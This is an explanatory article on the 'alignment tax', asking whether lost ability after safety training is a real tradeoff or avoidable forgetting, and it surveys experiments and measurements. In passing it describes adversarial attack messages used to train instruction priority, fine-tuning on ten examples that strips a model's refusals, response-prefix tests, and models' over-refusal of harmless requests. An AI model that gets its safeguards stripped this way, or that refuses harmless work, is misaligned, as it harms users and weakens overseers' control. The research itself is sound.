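# Is the Alignment Tax a Real Tradeoff or Avoidable Forgetting?

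## What is the alignment tax, and what would show that it is forgetting?

The alignment tax is the drop in general ability that often follows when developers train a language model to be safe or to follow human preferences. For example, a model may solve fewer mathematics problems after this training than before, even though the training did not involve mathematics. Researchers disagree about why this happens. The drop may be a real tradeoff, in which making a model safer necessarily makes it less capable. Or it may be catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier skills when it trains on something new. In that case, a better training procedure could prevent it.

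In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike (2022) argued that even a 10% loss of performance might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can switch to a rival whose less aligned model does their task better. Unless engineering can remove the tax, companies will continue to have a reason to skimp on safety.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model gains most of its knowledge and general skill at this stage. A pretrained model continues text, which is a poor fit for someone who wants a question answered, so developers add further stages, together called post-training.

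The simplest of these is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on example answers written by people or other models. The model still learns to predict the next token, but from a far narrower range of text. In safety training, the examples typically pair a harmful question with a refusal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works from comparisons. In the version that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers talked with a model of the AI company Anthropic, saw two possible replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. A second model, the preference model, learned from these choices to give any reply a score, and reinforcement learning then pushed the assistant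 towards replies with high scores. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, set the goal of making the average reward as large as possible. Written out as a sum, that average is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_x p(x)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid x)\;r(x,a),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $p(x)$ the share of prompts that are $x$, $a$ an answer, $r$ the reward and $\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that answer. Ability at translation or arithmetic does not appear in this expression. Whatever happens to it during training happens as a by-product.

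Three algorithms recur in the literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples answers from the model, scores them and raises the probability of the better ones, while limiting the size of each update. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of answers, without a separate preference model, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each by how far its score is above or below the group's average. GRPO is a common choice for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), these models show no obvious difference in structure from ordinary chat models. Their extra ability comes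 from training, so further training might damage it.

To see how far training has moved a model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of output probabilities $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree and grows as $P$ puts weight on answers that are unlikely under $Q$. Suppose the original model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the trained model from the original is then $0.9\ln 1.8 + 0.1\ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The divergence of the original from the trained model is about 0.51, so the order matters. RLHF usually subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward, which keeps the model near its starting point. Bai and colleagues found that for much of training the reward rose roughly in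 line with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

A model that has moved far from its starting point hasn't necessarily lost abilities, though. For example, it may have adopted a more polite style and still get every sum right. Researchers also can't infer much about drift on other tasks, such as French translation, from the divergence they measure on chat prompts.

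### Where the term comes from, and the usual formula

The term "alignment tax" is older than most measurements of it. The earliest use cited in Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry is an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, Yudkowsky (2017) had argued that aligning an advanced AI takes extra code and testing and rules out doing everything the fastest way. Wiktionary quotes Christiano as calling the tax the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", which covers time, money and computing power as well as ability. The *alignment tax* entry on the forum LessWrong describes two extremes, "No Tax", where aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one, and "Max Tax", where aligning a system eliminates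 all of its performance.

The meaning of "alignment tax" narrowed once researchers had language models to test. In a short section titled "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) treated the tax as the difference in benchmark scores with and without the alignment method. Leike then distinguished a performance tax from a development tax (researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). Only the performance tax can result from forgetting. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the name for the same kind of loss in reasoning models.

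The formula in general use is a subtraction. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}})-\Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the score on a suite of general tests, $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ the weights before safety training and $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ the weights after it. A model that falls from 70 to 64 has paid a tax of 6 points. If it rises to 72, the tax is negative, an alignment bonus. Some papers turn the subtraction round: *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a recent method for reasoning models, takes the score after training minus the score before, so that a tax appears there as a negative number.

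Papers also differ in which model they treat as "before" alignment, so a tax of 5 points in two papers can reflect damage from different stages of training. Lin and colleagues compare the model after RLHF with the same model after instruction tuning, an earlier round of SFT, so they leave out any loss caused by the instruction tuning itself. Sun and colleagues define their baseline as the pretrained model but ran their experiments on the Instruct versions of Qwen and Llama, which their developers had already post-trained.

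We can use the same scores to measure how well a remedy works. The recovery fraction is the score after the remedy minus the taxed score, divided by the original score minus the taxed score. If a remedy raises the model in the example from 64 to 68, it has recovered four of the six lost points, or about 0.67. The recovery fraction is of little use unless the model is still as safe as it was before the remedy, since undoing the safety training would give a fraction of 1.

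### Three ways to lose points

The subtraction establishes that a score fell. At least three different things could have happened to the model.

One is that training overwrote the skill. A neural network has no separate compartment for safety, and the weights that produce refusals also take part in algebra. Sun and colleagues spell out the mechanism. Let $g_{\text{math}}$ be the gradient of the model's error on mathematics, that is, the direction in which a change of the weights increases that error fastest, and let $g_{\text{safe}}$ be the same for the error on safety examples. A training step moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{safe}}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and to a first approximation this changes the error on mathematics by

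$$-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{math}},\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle.$$

When the two gradients are at right angles, the step does no harm. When they point in partly opposite directions, each step that improves safety makes the model somewhat worse at mathematics, and training doesn't correct this because the safety data contain no mathematics problems. This loss is forgetting in the strict sense, but it doesn't imply that safety and mathematics are incompatible. The inner product describes one step from one point, and a different route through the space of weights may lead to a model that is good at both.

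Another possibility is that the model still has the skill but no longer shows it. Askell and colleagues provided the clearest demonstration, somewhat by accident, that a tax can arise without overwriting. Their main alignment method was a 4,600-word prompt of fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, placed before each input. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models do significantly worse, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did somewhat better. Because a prompt changes no weights, the small models could program as well as before once it was removed, yet the usual formula would count their lower scores as an alignment tax.

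It is harder to establish whether training can hide a skill in a similar way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, discusses the "shallow alignment hypothesis" that some post-training changes refusals and other visible behaviour more readily than underlying knowledge and reasoning. It finds evidence compatible with this hypothesis in selected models, but cautions that the evidence does not show that post-training affects only style.

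The remaining possibility is that the two goals call for different outputs. If someone asks for help with a dangerous act, the most helpful answer differs from the safe one, and no arrangement of the weights can produce both. Bai and colleagues measured this tension in preference models. A model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the other kind.

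Training often combines such goals into a single weighted sum, $R_{\text{total}}=\sum_i w_i R_i$, and *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) attributes the alignment tax to the competition this creates between objectives. That seems right only for prompts where the objectives have different best answers, because an answer that is best on every objective wins whatever the weights $w_i$. The best answers rarely differ on a reading-comprehension test or a set of equations, so a drop on such tests needs another explanation, such as forgetting, hiding or limited capacity in a small model. Over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, could also be avoided without giving up either goal if the model could tell the two kinds of request apart, even though it looks like a conflict of goals.

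Showing that a particular loss is forgetting requires ruling out both alternatives. The best evidence against a conflict of goals is a second model, trained from the same starting point, that reaches the same level of safety without the drop in score. Researchers try to build such a model by mixing data from earlier training into the safety training (replay), by freezing the original weights and training only a small low-rank addition to them (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), or by interpolating between the weights from before and after safety training (weight averaging). Success shows that the loss was avoidable, but it doesn't show whether the first model had lost the skill or still had it and didn't display it.

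Testing whether the model has lost the skill takes a different experiment, on the damaged model itself. If a changed prompt, a few worked examples or very brief retraining restores the old score, much of the skill must have survived. If the model relearns the material at about the pace of a model that never had it, overwriting is the better explanation. Part of a drop can come from overwriting and part from skills that survive but no longer show up in the score, and the usual formula adds the two together.

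### One method's curve and the best possible curve

Most papers on the alignment tax plot safety against ability, and much of the argument over whether the tax is unavoidable is about how to read that plot. In terms borrowed from economics, one result dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) states this definition formally and uses it to select training examples. The results that nothing dominates make up the Pareto frontier, along which more safety means less ability and vice versa. A result inside the frontier is a poor choice because some other result dominates it.

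Papers are not always clear about which frontier they mean. Training with one method at several strengths, or stopping it at several points, gives a set of models, and the best of them form that method's frontier. The attainable frontier is the best that any training method, including those not yet invented, could reach with the same model size and data. Experiments only produce the frontiers of particular methods, but claims about how much capability a model must lose to become safer are about the attainable frontier.

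Suppose a laboratory starts from one model and trains it with method A at three strengths. Months later, another laboratory does the same with method B.

| Model | Safety score | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 70 |
| Method A, light | 70 | 68 |
| Method A, medium | 80 | 62 |
| Method A, heavy | 90 | 50 |
| Method B, light | 75 | 69 |
| Method B, medium | 85 | 68 |
| Method B, heavy | 93 | 66 |

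Under method A, raising safety from 70 to 90 lowers ability by 18 points, a steep and regular tradeoff of nearly a point for a point. A paper that tested only method A could report in good faith that safety and ability are in tension. But each of A's three models scores lower on both than the B model of the same strength, so A's curve doesn't show how much ability must be lost to gain safety. The 16-point gap in ability between A's heavy model and B's was avoidable.

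B's curve slopes too, but we shouldn't assume it shows the smallest possible loss, since a method C might keep all 70 points. B shows that this model can reach a safety score of 93 while losing no more than 4 points, which puts an upper bound on the necessary loss. Trying other methods can lower that bound, but it can't show that any loss is unavoidable.

A single better method can therefore refute the claim that a loss is unavoidable, but no number of failed methods can prove it, because the claim is about all possible methods. If a hundred quite different methods all ended up on the same curve, one would start to suspect a real limit, but the next method could still overturn that suspicion. Something like the invented example happened when Lin and colleagues tried a range of standard remedies for forgetting. They found that these remedies reduced the tax only by giving up some of the reward,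 and then that plain weight averaging beat nearly all of them.

The better method refutes A's curve only if it starts from the same model and its advantage is larger than the noise in the tests. Its models must also be as safe as their scores suggest. If B's models had only learned the phrasing of the harmful questions on the safety test, a score of 93 would be weak evidence of safety, and A's curve might be closer to the truth.

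A floor on the alignment tax, meaning a loss that no method can avoid, has to come from an argument about the tasks themselves. If a safety policy forbids the answer that earns the point on a chemistry test, we know without running an experiment that every method that obeys the policy loses that point.

Given these distinctions, the main positions in the literature contradict each other less than their wording suggests. Lin and colleagues call the tax "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue", based on language tasks on which small models got worse during RLHF. Huang and colleagues describe a tradeoff that seems unavoidable, but they limit the claim to a pipeline in which safety training follows reasoning training, so their evidence concerns the tradeoff frontiers of particular methods. Bai and colleagues report "essentially no cost to performance" from RLHF in their larger models, but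 severe taxes in their smaller ones.

The argument that some of the tax is unavoidable is theoretical. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a frontier between safety and ability from assumptions about how models represent them. The paper divides the tax into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that remains at any scale. Young suggests that the second part may affect skills such as persuasive writing, where the ability to persuade may be the same as the ability to manipulate.

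## How much ability do models lose in safety training?

Measured losses range from nothing to about half of a model's score on reasoning tests, and some models score higher after safety training. The largest losses occur in small models and after brief fine-tuning on refusals alone. Developers who trained large models on a broader mix of data mostly report changes of a few points in either direction.

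### Early results: small models lost ability, large ones didn't

The earliest measurements used a very light form of alignment. Askell and colleagues, whose prompt of polite conversations made small models worse at programming and large ones somewhat better, also trained the effect of that prompt into the weights, a technique they named context distillation. The model learns to behave without the prompt as it would have behaved with it. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ a passage of ordinary text, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, then training minimises

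$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, both the prompt and context distillation slightly reduced accuracy, by about as much in large models as in small ones. But changing the test's format affected scores much more than the prompt did, so the loss is hard to interpret.

Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense. The small models got worse. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests, where the model sees only the question, and stayed level on few-shot tests, where it first sees several worked examples.

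The large models improved only when the prompt contained no worked examples, so RLHF probably made them better at responding to a bare question and added little knowledge. A pretrained model can fail a zero-shot question because nothing in the prompt makes clear what kind of answer is wanted, and worked examples supply that information. The few-shot scores are therefore the better measure of lost knowledge, and on average they showed no loss in the large models.

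Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. They fine-tuned models on Python code, then gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation that included almost no code. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the small models got worse and the larger ones improved. The 52-billion-parameter model's gain was modest, but it remained when the researchers searched for the best sampling settings for each version. With a couple of code examples in its prompt, the model without RLHF did slightly better than the one with it.

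To explain why size would matter, Bai and colleagues point to earlier evidence that larger networks are less prone to catastrophic forgetting. But they note in a footnote that the conversations in their feedback data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training text was closer to what the large models already tended to write. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from the data. OpenAI guarded against such losses differently in InstructGPT, from the same year, by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF.

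### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI made a similar comparison on a far more capable model. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists scores before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, from the American law school admission test to a sommelier's theory paper. The average was 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. GPT-4 did worse on 15 exams after RLHF and better on 13. Its score fell from 90.0% to 76.7% in microeconomics and rose from 58.3% to 71.7% in chemistry. Many of these exams are short, so the changes may be mostly noise. The microeconomics exam has 30 questions, and the fall amounts to four of them. On the longest exam, a medical one with 1,080 questions, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%, or by about 35 questions. The average across exams rose by 0.3 points, but it falls by about 0.2 points if we weight each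 exam by its number of questions, so RLHF made no real difference to the overall score.

This is good evidence that RLHF can leave a large model's exam knowledge intact. The model before RLHF was not at an obvious disadvantage, because the prompts contained worked examples with explanations. But OpenAI left out the free-response questions because it judged that its method of sampling answers probably favours a model that follows instructions. Exam accuracy also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The comparison covers RLHF as a whole, so a gain from the rest of the training could mask a small loss from the safety part.

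### The safety tax in reasoning models

Huang and colleagues reported much larger losses in 2025. They took three reasoning models, s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek-32B below), and fine-tuned all the weights of each with five passes over 1,000 safety examples. By their account, all three began as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model.

They did this separately with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every harmful question comes with the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. In SafeChain, which other researchers had built, a long chain of thought considers the request before the refusal. To measure reasoning, Huang and colleagues used AIME 2024 (30 competition problems in mathematics), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). Their harmful score is the percentage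 of 1,000 harmful questions that drew an answer which a moderation model classed as harmful, so lower is safer. These are the results for s1.1-32B:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
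| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

Reasoning training raised the chat model's average reasoning accuracy by 22.64 points but also made it far more willing to answer harmful questions. About ten minutes of safety training with DirectRefusal on eight GPUs removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.91 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than the original chat model. Safety training with SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.09 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

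By a rough calculation from these results, s1.1-32B lost about 0.52 points of reasoning for each point its harmful score fell with DirectRefusal, and about 0.24 with SafeChain. This doesn't make SafeChain the better method, because removing the last harmful answers may reduce reasoning more than removing the first ones.

The picture changes with the other two models, for which Huang and colleagues report GPQA alone:

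| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 | 60.40 | 0.80 | 30.80 |
| DeepSeek-32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.70 | 6.30 | 42.10 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.50 | 1.20 | 30.50 |

Every model trained on DirectRefusal lost about 15 points or more. With SafeChain, DeepSeek-32B lost only about one point. Huang and colleagues conjecture that this is because SafeChain's text came from a larger relative of DeepSeek-32B and so resembled what the model already wrote. But SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-32B's harmful score by less than nine points, compared with almost 30 for s1.1-32B. The loss may have been small because the familiar text did less damage, or because training on it changed the model less overall.

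LIMO-32B is the most informative case for deciding between tradeoff and forgetting. After training on SafeChain, it scored about eight points lower on GPQA, and its harmful score rose by one point. The GPQA drop can't have been a tradeoff for safety, because the model didn't become any safer by this measure.

The small differences deserve some caution, since the fall on AIME from 40.00 to 30.00 amounts to three problems. The DirectRefusal losses are too large and too consistent across models to dismiss in that way. They show how much damage one particular training method can do. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, on safety examples alone, and they leave open whether safety training by reinforcement learning has the same effect.

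### What developers report about their own models

Huang and colleagues modelled their pipeline on the one behind DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports scores for each stage of the original pipeline, and the scores show no loss of reasoning in the stage that contains the safety training. That stage consists of 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. The model is rewarded for correct answers in mathematics, code and logic, and in the last 400 steps it is also rewarded for preferred behaviour. Over the whole stage, the AIME 2024 score rose from 78.1 to 79.8. The clearest loss was on short factual questions in Chinese, where the score fell from 66.9 to 63.7.

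This doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the rewards for reasoning may have repaired or prevented damage from the safety rewards. Still, developers can evidently include safety training without ending up with a model that reasons worse. The DeepSeek researchers did accept a slight loss of performance to make the chain of thought easier for people to read. They added a reward for keeping it in one language, even though a separate experiment showed that this reward slightly lowered performance.

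The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of ability that Alibaba's Qwen team chose to accept. After reasoning training, the 32-billion-parameter model was taught to answer without a long chain of thought when asked, and then went through general reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Over these last two stages, its score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while its score for following instructions precisely rose from 73.0 to 85.0. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skill at hard problems. Most of the AIME loss came before the general reinforcement learning, and none of the stages was purely about safety, so the loss comes from making the model versatile as much as from aligning it.

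*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, comes closer to the comparison we want because it compares the same model before and after training for safety and security. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an order of priority among instructions, in which the rules of the company running the system outrank a user's request, which in turn outranks text the model finds on a web page. During training, a second model repeatedly wrote new messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rules, and a short program checked each answer. The researchers also mixed in a small set of ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, to protect the model's abilities.

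The model's average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour when it had a safety policy to follow fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The science and mathematics tests showed no tax, with GPQA staying at 83% and AIME 2024 going from 93% to 94%. But the model's answers to everyday chat questions beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score for the style that users prefer fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

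*Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a narrower experiment on honesty, in which GPT-4.1 learned through fine-tuning to report its own hidden objectives. The model's scores on GPQA, AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, also did not change significantly.

Because several of these works used the same tests, we can put their results next to the worst case from Huang and colleagues:

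| Model and training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Quality of chat answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal | 40.0 → 13.3 | 58.6 → 35.4 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1, last stage | 78.1 → 79.8 | 71.2 → 71.5 | 62.1 → 87.6 (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
| Qwen3-32B, last two stages | 83.8 → 81.4 | 68.8 → 68.4 | 86.8 → 93.8 (Arena-Hard) |
| GPT-5-Mini, instruction priority | 93 → 94 | 83 → 83 | 71 → 66 (win rate against o1) |

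Of the three developers' rows, only GPT-5-Mini's describes training aimed mainly at safety and security. In the other two, general helpfulness training could easily account for the higher chat scores.

### What the size of the loss depends on

In 2022 model size looked like the main explanation. Larger models did lose less in Bai and colleagues' experiments, and not only on the general tests. When they gave harmlessness ten times the weight in training a preference model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. But Bai and colleagues saw no average loss in models with 13 billion parameters or more, while Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter models lost up to half of their reasoning score. A large model seems to tolerate a given kind of training better than a small one, but it can still lose ability if the training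 is harsh.

The choice of data had a large effect even with the model and the procedure held fixed, as the gap between DirectRefusal and SafeChain shows. DirectRefusal's thoughts were short and identical in every example, and the repetition may matter more than the brevity. A model trained on one-line thoughts may think too little about a mathematics problem, but this can't be the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and reasoning.

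*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) tests the effect of the data in a more controlled way, adding safety material between pretraining and post-training. One experiment held the total amount of data fixed and varied the share of unsafe prompts from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. Only the model trained with a 25% share kept the success rate of attacks below 9%, refusals of harmless requests below 10% and its average on general tests above 81%.

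The same work also varied what the safety documents contained. The full version covered the intent behind a request, the relevant knowledge and the likely consequences. When the researchers removed the consequences and retrained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack success rate rose from 10.9% to 21.9%, and the average on general tests dropped by 16.4 points. Removing the knowledge also worsened both results. Safety and ability fell together, whereas in a real tradeoff we would expect weaker safety to come with some gain in ability. Even the models trained on the reduced documents were safer and scored higher on general tests than the original model.

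Other training choices probably matter too. The DeepSeek and OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning and included tasks that exercised other abilities, while Huang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and included no such tasks. Their results differ as we would expect if either reinforcement learning or the added tasks protect a model's abilities. But the models, safety data and amount of training also differ, so we can't tell from this comparison which choice, if either, was responsible.

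The measured loss also depends on the test and the baseline model. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) uses open-ended questions about literature and language. Human graders gave the pretrained version of DeepSeek V3 a score of 2.7% and the post-trained version 40.5%. The usual subtraction gives an alignment bonus of almost 38 points, whereas GPT-4's scores on multiple-choice exams barely changed. Differences in prompts and output limits may explain part of the gap, but a model trained only to continue text is also poorly prepared to write an essay on request. If the safety part of DeepSeek V3's post-training had reduced its real skill by five points, the much larger gain from learning to answer questions would have hidden the loss in this comparison.

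## Is the lost ability erased, or only harder to bring out?

When researchers check whether a model has really lost a skill, they usually find that much of it survives. The evidence is strongest for memorised facts, and work from September 2026 extends the finding to mathematical reasoning. For reasoning models that got worse through safety training, such as those of Huang and colleagues, the evidence is still indirect.

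### Four tests

Each test tries to get the old ability out of the damaged model.

| Test | If the ability shows up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt | The weights still hold the skill | The skill may be gone, or this may be the wrong prompt |
| Put worked examples in the prompt | The weights still hold the skill, unless the examples taught it | As above |
| Retrain briefly on old examples | The skill probably survived, if a model that never had it learns more slowly | Overwriting is the likelier explanation |
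| Read the model's internal activity | The information is still there, but the model may be unable to use it | The information is gone, or in a form that the method can't detect |

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023) that fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt. If so, it makes sense to try a different prompt when an ability seems lost. A model trained on hundreds of refusals might answer an algebra question with a one-line reply, even though it could still solve the problem. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the finding that a different prompt can restore lost capabilities. Worked examples can have a similar effect because they make the task explicit.

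Researchers often read a model's internal activity with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output). *Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) uses probes to define two kinds of forgetting. Forgetting is shallow if the model's own answers get worse but a probe can still recover the right ones, and deep if the probe gets worse too. Deep forgetting was negligible in the paper's image classifiers that started from pretrained weights. It's less clear what a probe can show about a skill like mathematics, because a probe might find the right next step in the activations of a model that can no longer carry out twenty steps in a row.

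### Facts that survive a collapse

The cleanest retraining test uses facts that can't be inferred from other knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented people with random birthdays, universities and employers. They pretrained a small model on facts about 100,000 of them and taught it to answer questions about those people. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps.

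Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so retraining couldn't have taught the model the answers to the test questions. Yet accuracy on those questions returned to nearly 100% when retraining started from any point in those 150 steps, and to 96% when it started from the end of the training on new people. They conclude that the model had kept its knowledge but lost "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task.

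Palit and colleagues looked at what hides such facts. They also used invented people, and chose the new ones so that all their answers came from one set of cities, employers and so on, while the old facts they tracked had answers from another set. Recall of the old facts collapsed, partly came back as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. To separate the causes, they split the change in the model's scores for the possible answers to an old question $a$, after $t$ steps of training, into two parts:

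$$z_a(t)-z_a(0)=c(t)+v_a(t).$$

$c(t)$ is the average change over all the old questions of the same type, and $v_a(t)$ is the part specific to question $a$. The common part raises the new cities' scores on all of these questions, so an old answer such as Boston scores below them even if it still scores above every other old city. When Palit and colleagues subtracted $c(t)$, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The collapse was therefore a loss of access, while the decline was gradual damage to individual facts.

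They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model pretrained on real text. Recall of the old facts partly recovered during training when the new facts were arbitrary, but never recovered when they were about real products, whose names hint at their manufacturers. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix brought back most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Because this undoes a little of the training, it is a less clean test than a new prompt. Still, someone who looked only at the product-fact scores would have concluded that the old knowledge was gone.

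DirectRefusal, the harsher of Huang and colleagues' two datasets, uses the same one-line thought in every example. That repetition could plausibly cause a common shift of this kind, but Palit and colleagues studied only facts.

### Why quick relearning isn't proof

Retraining is harder to interpret when the missing ability is a skill, because practice on some algebra problems can teach a model to solve others. A fast recovery might mean the skill was hidden, or that it is easy to learn.

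Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, dealt with this by adding a control. They trained small models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists. The control model had never seen a twist in pretraining. All of them then trained on stories with twists. Two of the fine-tuned models are the easiest to compare with the control, because they started from the same point, with twists in 12% of their stories:

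| Steps of retraining | Control | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% and 12% |
| 30 | 31% | 44% and 56% |
| 300 | 44% | 69% and 81% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 75% and 81% |

The fine-tuned models had a clear head start over the control, so some of the skill had survived. But the control also rose from 12% to 31% in 30 steps, and without it we might have taken a gain like that as a sign of hidden skill. The percentages look like counts out of about 16 stories, so the exact gaps are unreliable.

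Jain and colleagues describe what fine-tuning adds as a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that stays mostly intact. In a simpler counting task, they could restore the original skill by deleting 5 to 15 neurons, provided the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (the size of each training step).

Some well-known results about safety behaviour, where the ability lost in further training is refusal rather than mathematics, are weaker because they lack a control. Zheng and colleagues removed a chat model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, then restored them to about 99% with ten more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that ten safety examples reversed the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and that 50 reversed the damage from 5,000. These results fit the idea that the refusals were only hidden. However, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded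 Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reports that ten examples were also enough to make s1.1-7B, a reasoning model with weak safety, refuse effectively. If a model can learn to refuse that easily, relearning quickly is weak evidence that it had kept the ability.

The same problem affects a test that changes no weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" made harmful answers much rarer, and took this as a sign that safety-relevant knowledge had survived. But *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) had already tested such openings on models with no safety training. Starting the answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the pretrained Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Pretraining alone teaches a model how to continue an apology, so the drop doesn't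 show whether any safety training has survived.

### Reasoning that a few updates bring back

The most thorough test on reasoning comes from Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, who set thresholds for each conclusion before running the experiments. Sheikh trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The "drilled" copy saw 579 solutions about eight times each, while the "once-trained" copy saw 4,480 solutions once. Both then trained on material that taught no mathematics. Here are their scores on 221 competition problems, in per cent:

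| Later training | Drilled | Once-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| One pass over everyday instructions | 86.0 | 94.8 |
| 20 updates on instructions at three times the learning rate | 59.3 | 94.7 |
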